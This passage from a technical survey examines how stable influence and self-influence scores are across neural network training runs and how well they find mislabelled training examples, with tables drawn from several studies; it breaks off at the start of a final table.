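A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum, so anyone who trains it fully on the same data gets the same self-influence scores. A neural network can reach different parameters each time, depending on its random starting parameters, the order of the training examples, and the batch size. *f-INE* describes two training runs on MNIST that differed only in the order of two images of the same digit. Existing methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

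A network's score for an example is therefore a random quantity, with a mean and a spread. For example $i$ in run $k$, write

$$s_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the example's mean score over all possible runs and $e_{ik}$ is the deviation in this one. If the deviations are independent and their variance is $c$ times the variance of the means, the scores from two runs have a correlation of $1/(1+c)$. When noise and signal are equally large, this is 0.5.

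### Influence on test examples

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this agreement for influence on test examples. They trained small convolutional networks on 800 to 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, or As from Bs. They varied the initialisation, data order and batch size one at a time, and compared the training images' influence on 200 test images between runs. The ranges below cover both data sets and all three changes.

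| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Overlap of the top tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.00 to 0.12 | 10 to 27 |
| Influence functions, exact inverse Hessian | 0.00 to 0.07 | 26 to 33 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 to 0.95 | 56 to 79 |

Two random rankings would share 10 per cent of their top tenth. Leave-one-out retraining, the usual standard for judging the other methods, gave rankings that hardly agreed between runs, which limits how well any estimate can match a single run. If two runs correlate at 0.04, even a perfect estimate of the mean scores can correlate at only $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ with one of them. Some of the low correlations that Basu and colleagues reported for deep networks may reflect this limit.

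In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the effect of removing one training image could be distinguished from noise. They used 150 MNIST images from three classes and compared 50 saved models trained with each image to 50 trained without it. When only the batches varied, the average p-value was 0.025, so the typical effect was detectable. When the initialisation varied, it was 0.331. The effect was also harder to detect in larger models. Adding one layer raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370 when only the batches varied, and using a vision transformer raised it to 0.786.

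### Self-influence in two language models

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, ran a similar test for self-influence. They trained each of two models twice, changing the batch size, data order and initialisation seed together, and compared the two rankings of the training set. The first model was a 220-million-parameter LongT5 fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. The second was a 60-million-parameter Transformer trained from scratch on Paracrawl to translate. They computed influence functions with Arnoldi iteration, keeping 30 directions of curvature.

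| Score | Layers | LongT5: rank correlation | LongT5: top-tenth overlap (%) | Transformer: rank correlation | Transformer: top-tenth overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | First | 0.78 | 78 | 0.73 | 41 |
| Influence function | Last | 0.93 | 88 | 0.73 | 51 |
| Influence function | All | 0.80 | 78 | 0.77 | 45 |
| TracIn | First | 0.94 | 80 | 0.87 | 63 |
| TracIn | Last | 0.95 | 87 | 0.90 | 65 |

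Even with the better overlaps, it is uncertain whether many examples belong in the top tenth. Natural Questions has 276,000 training examples, so at an overlap of 78 per cent, about 6,000 of the 27,600 examples in one run's top tenth are missing from the other's.

The Transformer is the harder test. The two LongT5 runs probably began at nearly the same point, because fine-tuning starts from parameters set by earlier training. The Transformer runs did not, and their top tenths agreed less. Bejan and colleagues suggest that agreement was also lower because more than 90 per cent of Paracrawl is noise. If most of the data deserves a high score, small differences in score decide which examples reach the top tenth.

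They contrast these figures with K and Søgaard's for influence on test examples, a rank correlation below 0.07 and an overlap of at most 32.77 per cent, and conclude that self-influence is much more stable. But those two figures are for influence functions alone. With TracIn, influence on test examples was about as stable in K and Søgaard's networks as self-influence was in the language models. For influence functions, the two studies also used different models, data and treatments of the Hessian. K and Søgaard inverted the whole matrix and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot, while Arnoldi iteration discards the flat directions that make the inverse unstable. The gap could come from the treatment of the Hessian as easily as from the difference between self-influence and influence on test examples.

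Changing the model reduced the agreement further. For influence functions over all layers, the rank correlation was 0.80 between two runs of the same LongT5 model. It fell to 0.62 when the second model was a larger LongT5, with 770 million parameters, and to 0.59 when the second model used a different attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another. With only the last layers, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.43 for the larger model and 0.29 for the different attention mechanism. The last layers therefore gave the most stable scores across seeds but the least stable across architectures, so agreement between seeds does not show that a ranking reflects the data alone. Bejan and colleagues advise against reusing one model's scores for a model of different capacity.

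Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, found a similar dependence in image networks. They trained 40 copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and computed several scores of how difficult each training image was, including the length of its loss gradient at epoch 20. For most scores, the values for eight images were enough to tell a ResNet from a VGG, another common image network, without error. Scores also varied more between runs for difficult images, the ones someone looking for wrong labels most wants to rank.

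### Why self-influence may be steadier

When a positive definite matrix replaces the inverse Hessian, self-influence is a sum of squares, so its terms cannot cancel, unlike those of an inner product between two different gradients. For example, suppose the matrix is the identity, a training gradient has length 10, and a test gradient has length 1. If the angle between them is 85° in one training run and 95° in the next, the training example's influence on the test example changes from 0.87 to −0.87, but its self-influence is 100 in both runs.

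K and Søgaard's results for influence functions fit this account, because the top tenths overlapped by 26 to 33 per cent even though the rank correlation was near zero. If each influence kept its size between runs but had a random sign, the correlation would be zero and the overlap would be 50 per cent. If the sizes were only partly stable and the signs were unstable, the overlap would fall between 50 per cent and the 10 per cent expected by chance.

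TracIn's influence on test examples counts against the explanation, because it is also an inner product and it was stable. It may have been stable because the task had only two classes. A training 0 usually helps the model with a test 0 and hurts it with a test 1, whatever the seed, so the sign of the influence would rarely change. A direct test would compute both kinds of influence in the same networks, with the same matrix, on a task with many classes.

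The true effect of removing a training example may also be easier to distinguish from the variation between runs when it is measured on that example rather than on a test example, at least if the model has memorised a wrong label. Removing an ordinary example that the other data support has little effect on the loss for either.

A stable score can still be wrong. Kirsch found that gradient lengths before training mostly reflect the brightness of the image. A ranking by them would therefore be almost the same for every seed but would contain no information about labels. Nguyen and colleagues saw a milder case, in which the cosine of the angle between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 when the initialisation varied, against 0.331 for retraining. They call this overconfident and warn against estimates that vary much less than the effect they are supposed to measure. A stable ranking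 also doesn't guarantee that deleting the top examples will help. In Bejan and colleagues' own experiments, deleting them helped on some test sets and not on others.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), treat a training run as one random draw from a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed from the training set. One can compare the two distributions by their means, by their variances, or by how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

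Measuring influence by the change in the average prediction or by the change in how much predictions vary between training runs can change which example counts as most influential. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, but removing its neighbour made the predictions vary far more between runs while barely moving their average. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score compares averages, namely how often models predict an example's label correctly when trained with and without that example.

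They also derive the influence function without assuming convexity. Reduce the weight of $z$ in the average training loss by a small amount $\epsilon$ and follow how far the parameters drift from their original path, per unit of $\epsilon$. Call this drift $v_t$. On average over random batches, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes it to

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \eta_t\,(g_z - H v_t),$$

with $g_z$ and $H$ taken at the current parameters. The missing pull of $z$ pushes the drift outwards, and the curvature pulls it back. If the run settles at a minimum, the drift stops changing when $Hv = g_z$, so $v = H^{-1}g_z$. With a curvature of 2, a gradient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the drift closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5 at every step.

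This needs only a local minimum, and different runs can reach different ones. Adding $v/n$ to the parameters of each trained model then gives an approximate sample of the models that training without $z$ would produce. The proof also requires that the learning rate shrink at a suitable rate, that every non-zero curvature be bounded away from zero, and that $g_z$ have no component along a flat direction, where nothing would stop the drift from growing. Real networks have many curvatures close to zero, so the second condition is restrictive.

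Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still meaningful. They trained 500 small networks to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained with each of four examples left out. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for single runs, but for averages over runs it approached 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds. They made these predictions by following the drift through training instead of using the final Hessian. Four examples is also a small sample for a correlation.

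Their data-pruning experiment compares predictions for one run with predictions for the average run. They trained ten Swin transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and used influence functions to choose the 5,000 training images whose removal was predicted to reduce validation loss the most. They removed either a separate set for each model, based on its own scores, or one shared set, based on the average scores across all ten models, and then retrained each model with its original seed. Removing either kind of set improved test accuracy over training on all the data, and removing the shared set improved it more on average.

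They argue that if influence functions predicted what happens to a particular run, the set chosen from each model's own scores should do at least as well as the shared set. But the shared set uses scores averaged over ten times as many measurements, so it could win just because its scores are less noisy. Choosing each model's images from the average scores of the other nine would show whether its own scores add anything. The experiment used influence on held-out loss, so it supports averaging influence scores but does not test whether self-influence finds outliers.

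### What averaging buys and costs

Averaging scores over $E$ independently trained models divides the noise variance by $E$, so the correlation between two such averages is $1/(1 + c/E)$. If a single pair of runs has correlation $\rho$, reaching a correlation of 0.9 takes

$$E = \frac{9\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

models in each average. Treating Bejan and colleagues' rank correlations as ordinary ones, four models would be enough for even their least stable scores. K and Søgaard's influence functions had an ordinary correlation of 0.008 between runs on MNIST, which would require about 1,100.

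K and Søgaard averaged scores over 20 models. For TracIn on MNIST, the rank correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.94 and the overlap of the top tenth from 62 to 82 per cent. For leave-one-out retraining, the rank correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and for influence functions it stayed at zero. Twenty models may be too few for influence functions, but more might not help. If the damped curvature can fall close to zero in some runs, dividing by it produces an enormous score that dominates the average, so a median over runs would be safer.

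A high correlation also allows individual examples to change rank. When Kwok and colleagues compared two averages over five runs each, the median image moved by 3 to 10 per cent of the data set, depending on the score, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places in CIFAR-10.

Influence scores from two trained models can be enough to predict whether training more is worthwhile. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimated the noise from differences between the models' scores. They used it to forecast how well scores averaged over more models would correlate with the effect of training on random subsets of the data. Forecasts from two models, or five for one especially noisy method, were within 0.008 of the measured correlations. The noise in retraining itself varied widely between tasks. Its variance was 3.43 times that of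 the signal for an image network on CIFAR-10, but 0.19 times for the language model BERT on a question-answering task.

Two examples can have the same mean effect but different spreads across runs, and averaging doesn't show which one to remove. *f-INE* describes one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

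Averaging over more models takes more computation and storage, because each model must be trained, stored and run over the data to compute gradients. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the independent models with variants of a few, made by either switching off random units in a trained network or fine-tuning small matrices added to it. This cut training time and storage by up to 80 per cent and the time to compute scores by up to 60 per cent, while estimating influence on test examples with similar accuracy. But variants of one network share its starting point, so averaging them cannot remove the noise that comes from initialisation, which was the larger part of the noise in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Removing it still requires several networks trained from different random starts.

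## How well self-influence finds wrong labels in deep networks, compared with simpler scores

A ranking that stays the same across training runs helps with data cleaning only if mislabeled examples are near the top. To check this, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually corrupt some labels themselves and see where those examples rank.

### Measuring detection

Three measures are common:

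- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label outranks a randomly chosen correct one. Random order gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- Average precision follows a reviewer down the list. At each wrong label, one notes what share of the examples so far were wrong, and then averages these shares. Random order gives roughly the error rate.
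- The share found in the top 20 per cent is the fraction of all wrong labels that a reviewer would find by checking a fifth of the data.

Suppose a score ranks ten examples, and the two with wrong labels come first and fourth. The wrong labels outrank correct ones in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. The average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75, and the top 20 per cent contains half of the wrong labels.

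When errors are rare, even a score with a high AUROC can lead people to check many correct labels. At an AUROC of 0.97, on average, 3 per cent of the correct labels rank above a given wrong one. In a set of 50,000 images with 500 errors, that is nearly 1,500 correctly labelled images, about three times the number of errors.

### Random, confusable and human errors

Random errors are the easiest to find. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 for a clear photograph of a cat, but the label is "truck", the residual is almost 1. For an ambiguous photograph of a cat, the network might give 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The residual is then 0.6 for the wrong label "dog", barely more than the 0.5 for the correct label. Errors between similar classes also tend to repeat, so they can mask one another.

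Human errors have both problems, because people mislabel images that are hard to tell apart. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the CIFAR images with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. CIFAR-10N has three versions, based on three workers' labels for each image. "Aggregate" takes the majority vote and has 9.03 per cent wrong labels, "random" takes one worker's label (17.23 per cent), and "worst" takes a wrong label if any of the three workers gave one (40.21 per cent). CIFAR-100N has one version, with 40.20 per cent wrong.

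### High accuracy on a convex problem

Li and colleagues report some of the best detection figures for self-influence. They corrupted 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.970 and an average precision of 0.796. The top 20 per cent of the ranking contained 94.1 per cent of the wrong labels, so nearly half the images there were mislabelled, compared with a tenth of the whole dataset. On average, the mislabelled images scored 5.12 times as high as the others.

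But they trained only the final linear layer of their ResNet-18, on frozen ImageNet features, so the loss was convex. That layer has 5,130 parameters, about one for every ten images, so the average leverage is at most about 0.1 and most wrong labels keep a large residual. The result shows that self-influence works well in a convex model built on good features, but it is little evidence about a network that can change its features to memorise errors. Pruthi and colleagues trained a whole network on CIFAR-10 with confusable errors, and more than 80 per cent of the errors were among the 20 per cent of examples that TracIn ranked highest.

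Li and colleagues also give no figures for training loss on the same images, so it is unclear how much the inverse matrix in their score contributed.

Zhu and Cangelosi looked for errors already in MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network on the original labels, inspected the 20 images with the highest self-influence, and judged 16 of them to be mislabelled or ambiguous. For example, some 3s looked like badly formed 8s. They say that self-influence gives a better-grounded signal than the size of the loss. But they did not inspect the 20 images with the highest loss, which might have been mostly the same ones.

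### Removing human errors and retraining

Chhabra and colleagues tested self-influence on the human labels. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34, then for each score deleted the 5 per cent of training images ranked most harmful and trained again. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs. "Self" marks the self-influence versions of LiSSA and DataInf.

| Score used for deletion | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
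|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.87 ± 0.23 | 89.17 ± 0.31 | 82.27 ± 0.37 | 57.36 ± 0.43 |
| Self-confidence | 91.38 ± 0.19 | 90.09 ± 0.17 | 83.65 ± 0.21 | 60.51 ± 0.51 |
| Gradient tracing | 91.47 ± 0.21 | 89.98 ± 0.20 | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.73 ± 0.38 |
| LiSSA | 91.49 ± 0.34 | 90.05 ± 0.31 | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.48 ± 0.29 |
| DataInf | 91.46 ± 0.17 | 90.05 ± 0.38 | 83.40 ± 0.56 | 60.70 ± 0.31 |
| Self-LiSSA | 92.07 ± 0.15 | 89.58 ± 0.11 | 83.01 ± 0.34 | 59.48 ± 0.43 |
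| Self-DataInf | 91.41 ± 0.17 | 89.81 ± 0.37 | 83.15 ± 0.22 | 60.56 ± 0.28 |
| Gradient L1 norm | 91.86 ± 0.14 | 90.66 ± 0.33 | 84.20 ± 0.19 | 60.32 ± 0.42 |
| Gradient L2 norm | 92.21 ± 0.14 | 90.25 ± 0.22 | 82.99 ± 0.54 | 61.40 ± 0.22 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 ± 0.09 | 90.20 ± 0.07 | 83.72 ± 0.18 | 60.99 ± 0.27 |

Accuracy after retraining measures detection only indirectly. The "worst" labels include about 20,100 errors, so deleting 5 per cent of the images, or 2,500, could remove only about an eighth of the errors even if the score ranked the images perfectly.

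The difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. Deleting images with Self-LiSSA clearly helped, with gains over no deletion of 1.20, 0.41, 0.74 and 2.12 percentage points, or about 3 to 10 standard errors. Compared with ordinary LiSSA, it was 0.58 points better on the aggregate labels but worse on the other three sets, by 0.47, 0.37 and 1.00 points. Of these four gaps, only the 0.37-point one could easily be due to variation between runs.

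Even Self-LiSSA's advantage on the aggregate labels may be an accident of the 5 per cent cut-off. Chhabra and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10N test with 2.5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5 per cent of the images deleted, and LiSSA beat Self-LiSSA on the aggregate labels at all four of these cut-offs. Self-LiSSA's accuracy ranged from 91.32 to 92.07 per cent across the five cut-offs, a spread five times its standard deviation between runs.

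The L2 norm, itself a form of self-influence, did better than Self-LiSSA. Averaged over the five cut-offs, it led to accuracies of 92.5, 90.7 and 84.1 per cent on the three versions of CIFAR-10N, against 91.6, 89.5 and 82.8 per cent for Self-LiSSA. It also took about half a second to compute, compared with 30 seconds. So the LiSSA estimate of the inverse Hessian made self-influence worse in this network.

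Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with the same type of network and the same 5 per cent cut-off, but the order of the scores on CIFAR-100N was different:

| Score used for deletion, CIFAR-100N | Chhabra and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.36 ± 0.43 | 56.41 |
| LiSSA | 60.48 ± 0.29 | 59.24 ± 0.39 |
| Self-LiSSA | 59.48 ± 0.43 | 61.56 ± 0.56 |
| Gradient length, final checkpoint | 61.40 ± 0.22 | 61.99 ± 0.29 |

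Part of the reversal may come from LiSSA, because Yang and colleagues computed influence on a validation set and Chhabra and colleagues used the training set. That cannot explain the two-point difference for Self-LiSSA, which uses neither set. On the "worst" labels, the two papers' networks differ by 3.4 points before any deletion (85.66 against 82.27 per cent), although the stated training settings match. That gap is larger than the improvement from any score on those labels in either paper, so small differences between methods are weak evidence. Gradient length did well on CIFAR-100N in both studies. In the second, it had the best average of the established methods over five data sets, 82.45 per cent against 80.90 without deletion. Only the ensemble method that Yang and colleagues propose did better, at 82.93 per cent.

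### When loss and self-influence must agree

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, split an influence score into three factors: how strongly the loss on each of the two examples responds to the model's output, and how similar the model finds the examples. In self-influence, the two examples are the same, so the score is a squared loss term times a similarity term. For two classes this is the earlier product of squared residual and leverage factor:

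$$(1-p)^2 \cdot s, \qquad s = \phi^\top H^{-1}\phi.$$

Ranking by loss is the same as ranking by the residual, $1-p$. If the leverage factor $s$ is equal for all examples, self-influence also gives this ranking. If $s$ varies, the two scores can order a pair differently only when the values of $s$ differ by a larger ratio than the squared residuals do. With residuals of 0.9 and 0.3, the second example needs more than nine times the $s$ of the first to rank higher by self-influence, but with residuals of 0.99 and 0.9 it needs only more than 1.21 times. The rankings therefore differ most easily among examples that the model fits about equally badly, which are often the ones at the top of the list.

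With more classes, the rankings can differ even when every example has the same features. The last layer's gradient contains the whole error vector, whose length the EL2N score measures. Suppose a ten-class network gives two images a probability of 0.01 for their recorded labels, so that both have a loss of 4.6. If it puts the remaining 0.99 on one other class, the squared length of the error vector is 1.96. If it spreads the 0.99 evenly over the other nine classes, the squared length is 1.09. Gradient length therefore ranks an image confidently assigned to another class above one with no clear predicted class, which is useful for finding wrong labels. The effect is limited, because for a given probability $p$ of the recorded label in a ten-class model, the squared length can vary by a factor of at most 1.8.

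### Does self-influence beat loss or confidence?

Self-confidence ranks examples in the same order as the loss, so its results in Chhabra and colleagues' table also show how well the final loss would have done. Self-LiSSA beat self-confidence by 0.69 points on the aggregate labels and lost by 0.51, 0.64 and 1.03 points on the other sets. The L2 norm was clearly ahead on the aggregate labels and CIFAR-100N, about level on the random labels, and behind on the worst ones. The two other confidence scores in the table were within half a point of self-confidence on every set. One of them, the normalised margin, is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class.

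*Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2020) found that training loss detected flipped labels in time series better than influence functions did. The datasets were a synthetic anomaly-detection set, pen movements for 20 characters, and FordB, a two-class set from a public archive. The table shows the percentage of flipped labels found when the number of examples inspected equals the number flipped. The last column gives the best of six influence scores for each row, which a reviewer could not pick without already knowing which labels were flipped.

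| Data set | Labels flipped (%) | Found by training loss (%) | Found by the best influence score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 10 | 94.1 | 84.4 |
| Anomalies | 25 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Characters | 10 | 87.7 | 81.2 |
| Characters | 25 | 95.4 | 70.7 |
| FordB | 10 | 70.9 | 45.7 |
| FordB | 25 | 75.3 | 58.2 |

The loss failed to find the wrong labels in the anomaly data when Mercier and colleagues flipped half of the labels. The data had two classes, so after the flip the training labels no longer showed which was which. The model's accuracy was 17 per cent, so it had largely learned the classes the wrong way round, and the highest losses belonged mostly to correct labels. Two of the influence scores ranked 83 per cent of the flipped labels in the top half, but the other four ranked only 17 per cent there.

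All six scores measured influence on predictions, either class by class or over the whole set, rather than self-influence. Some could be positive or negative. The study is good evidence that training loss is a strong baseline, but not that it beats self-influence.

Pal and colleagues compared self-influence with loss more directly, on their age-group task and on a second task with four facial expressions and 20 per cent wrong labels. Without cleaning, test accuracy was 70.44 per cent for age and 78.95 per cent for expression. A small-loss method, which favours training examples with low loss, raised these to 74.92 and 83.55 per cent. Removing the photographs with the highest self-influence raised them to 81.23 and 93.42 per cent.

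These are large gains, but the two methods may differ in more than the score. The self-influence score includes checkpoints from before the network memorised the errors, but Pal and colleagues do not say when they measured the loss or how many photographs the small-loss method left out. Averaging the loss over the same checkpoints and removing the same number of photographs would make the comparison fairer. Pal and colleagues also report no spread over repeated runs. Oddly, with self-influence removal, accuracy on the age task rose from 79.2 per cent when a tenth of the labels were wrong to 81.2 per cent when three tenths were. If they removed a fifth of the photographs each time, at least half of those removed in the first case had correct labels, which might explain some of the rise.

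Self-influence's clearest advantage over loss is still in Koh and Liang's spam experiment, which used a convex model. For deep networks, the evidence supports computing the loss first, since it needs no gradients, and treating gradient length as a modest improvement that depends on the data.

### Errors that all go the same way

Labelling errors can be concentrated in one group, for example when doctors miss a disease more often than they report it falsely. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) simulated this by relabelling 20 per cent of the 9s in MNIST as 4s and training a small network to tell the two digits apart. They scored each training image by its average influence on the loss of the test images the network misclassified, rather than by self-influence, and used only the diagonal of the Hessian.

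At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90 per cent of the relabelled images and 0.40 per cent of the others, or roughly 1,070 errors and 42 false alarms. The score is well suited to one-sided errors like these. The relabelled 9s all push the network towards calling 9s "4", so together they cause many of its mistakes on test images, and the score can be used to link those mistakes to them. Because the relabelled images are similar, each would have a lower self-influence. Unlike self-influence, however, the score requires test images with correct labels.

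The result was weaker for chest X-rays from the large CheXpert data set. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the positive labels to negative, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Images with changed labels still tended to have higher scores, but many with correct labels did too. For one misclassified scan, 3 of the 10 most harmful training images had changed labels. Jørgensen and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 20 per cent, but they changed only positive labels, so if about half of the scans were positive, the chance rate would be nearer 10 per cent. At that rate, three or more out of ten would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the weaker separation may come from the difficulty of the images and from computing the Hessian for the last layer only.

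### Which layer to score

Most of these experiments used the last layer because its gradients are small enough to store. Yeh and colleagues argue that this is a poor choice for language models. They trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles by topic. For each layer, they computed a cancellation ratio, which is the total size of all the examples' gradient steps divided by the distance the weights moved. A high ratio means that the steps from different examples largely cancel out. The ratio was 1,863 for the first layer, which represents the words, and 2,966 for the last.

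To see whether this mattered, Yeh and colleagues deleted the training articles that each score marked as most helpful to a test article and retrained. The model's output for the correct topic fell by an average of 0.077 with first-layer scores and 0.016 with last-layer scores. They limit the claim to networks in which training changes every layer, so it does not apply to setups like Li and colleagues'.

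Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute that the first layer gives better influence scores than the last. They fine-tuned four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on noisy versions of eight language tasks, deleted the 30 per cent of training examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained with ten random seeds. Attention layers in the middle of the models usually gave the best scores, and a high cancellation ratio did not reliably predict a poor result. Ranking the examples separately by layer and adding up the ranks often worked better than averaging the scores, because it prevented a few very large values from dominating.

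Both papers measure influence on other examples, and neither conclusion applies directly to self-influence, because an example's gradient cannot cancel against itself. For example, Yeh and colleagues leave out the bias terms because these have a cancellation ratio more than six times that of the weights. But the gradient of the last layer's bias is exactly the error vector, so in self-influence it adds the part of the score that most resembles the loss. This may be why last-layer scores find so many wrong labels even though Feldman and Zhang found that most memorisation happens in earlier layers.

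## Outlier, mislabelled and harmful are different properties

Even a score that ranked every mislabelled example first would not settle which examples to delete. Whether a label is wrong does not depend on the rest of the data set, but whether an example is an outlier depends on the other training examples, and whether it is harmful depends on which measure of the model's behaviour is used. In the two-moons network, removing all the points with flipped labels along with a few correctly labelled ones appeared to lower test accuracy.

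The table shows how these properties usually combine, with accuracy on held-out data as the measure of harm.

| Example | Usual self-influence | Effect on held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a cat, labelled "truck" at random | High, though gradient-based scores fade with memorisation | Harmful |
| The only hairless cat, correctly labelled | High | Often useful |
| A dog and a fish in one photograph, labelled "dog" | High | Mixed |
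| A cat that looks like a dog, labelled "dog" | Often low | Harmful |
| One of many wolves all labelled "husky", or one of many planted examples that share a wrong label | Low | Harmful as a group |
| A second copy of an ordinary photograph | Low | Very little |

A low score does not prove that an example is safe to keep. The duplicate and the wolves both score low, but deleting the duplicate changes almost nothing, while correcting all the wolves would remove a whole class of mistakes. The wolves score low because they mask one another, though this is deduced from the leave-one-out definition, not measured on poisoned data.

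### Why it can pay to fit a lone example

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* treats a data set as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and very many rare. A model can't do well on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one member. When the training set contains only one member of a subpopulation, the data don't show whether that example comes from a rare subpopulation that will appear again or is an error.

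Suppose there are 1,000 rare subpopulations, each making up one photograph in 50,000, and the training set has 50,000 photographs. About 368 of the subpopulations will then appear in it exactly once. A model that never fits a lone example gets those groups wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 368/50,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. Fitting a lone wrong label does little harm by comparison, as long as it affects only predictions on very similar photographs. If most labels are right, it is therefore better to fit all the lone examples, including the mislabelled ones.

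The paper proves that, for standard long-tailed distributions, models do significantly worse without memorising when subpopulations outnumber training examples. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorising errors may make a model worse when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising may also help by letting a model combine what it memorised from separate rare examples.

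### What memorised images are worth

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by deleting the images with high memorisation scores. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images scored at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images, even though the high-scoring group included mislabelled and ambiguous pictures. Feldman and Zhang think removing random images did less damage because most of them are easy and add nothing.

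Anyone cleaning labels would delete far less than a third of the data, so this result doesn't show whether deleting only the top 1 per cent would help. Paul and colleagues' experiments with early error scores suggest that it might, since their best training subset left out the highest-scoring examples.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that helped the model classify a particular test image of the same class. They counted a pair if the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the chance of a correct prediction on the test image by at least 0.15.

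| Data set | Pairs | Test images in a pair | Share of the test set (%) | Test images in only one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92 | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depended heavily on a single training image, as the theory predicts for rare subpopulations. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the CIFAR-100 training images in the pairs, average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, and this drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

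They had picked these training images because each one helped a test image, so the loss is weak evidence about memorised images in general. At most 1,015 of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with scores above 0.25, or 5.6 per cent, belonged to a pair. A larger test set would reveal more pairs, but most of the memorised images gave no large benefit to any of the 10,000 test images. Usynin and colleagues likewise say that a model is likely to memorise every example from the tail, but that only some of them noticeably affect a test example.

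Some of the benefit also comes from overlap between the training and test sets. Influences above 0.4 almost always linked near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were lower, and most of those linked similar-looking images from different sessions.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* tested the theory on language tasks, and the survey of the long tail treats the results as further support for it.

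Feldman and Zhang warn that any technique that limits memorisation will hurt under-represented groups most. Deleting high-scoring examples carries the same risk, because photographs of a small group have few similar examples in the training set.

### Wrong labels that look right

Some wrong labels are harmful because they are plausible. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* that the most damaging wrong labels are those the network already predicts early in training. In the network's early features, these examples often lie close to the centre of the wrong class, so the network learns them as typical members of it. Yuan and colleagues argue that this disrupts the learning of simple patterns.

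They did not compute self-influence, but an example whose loss is low from early in training should have a low score. Suppose the cat that looks like a dog has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.999 for its wrong label at the four stages of training in the earlier example. Its squared residuals sum to 0.98, compared with 2.04 for the clear cat labelled "car" and 1.10 for the blurry cat with a correct label. A reviewer working down from the highest score would reach the blurry cat before the mislabelled cat that looks like a dog.

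Measuring how late a network learns each example has the same problem. *Late Stopping* (2023) describes a method that removes the examples learned last. This greatly reduces the share of wrong labels, but it also deletes some correctly labelled examples from rare subclasses and keeps mislabelled ones that resemble the main subclasses of the wrong class. The mislabelled examples it keeps are easier to learn with the wrong label than they were with the right one.

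### Deleting high scorers from language data

Bejan and colleagues ranked examples in language data sets by self-influence, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained. They tested the models on data from the same source as the training set and on data from other sources. F1 measures the overlap between predicted and recorded answers, and BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a human one. The comment data sets label comments as toxic or not.

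| Training data | Test data | Measure | All data | After filtering | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
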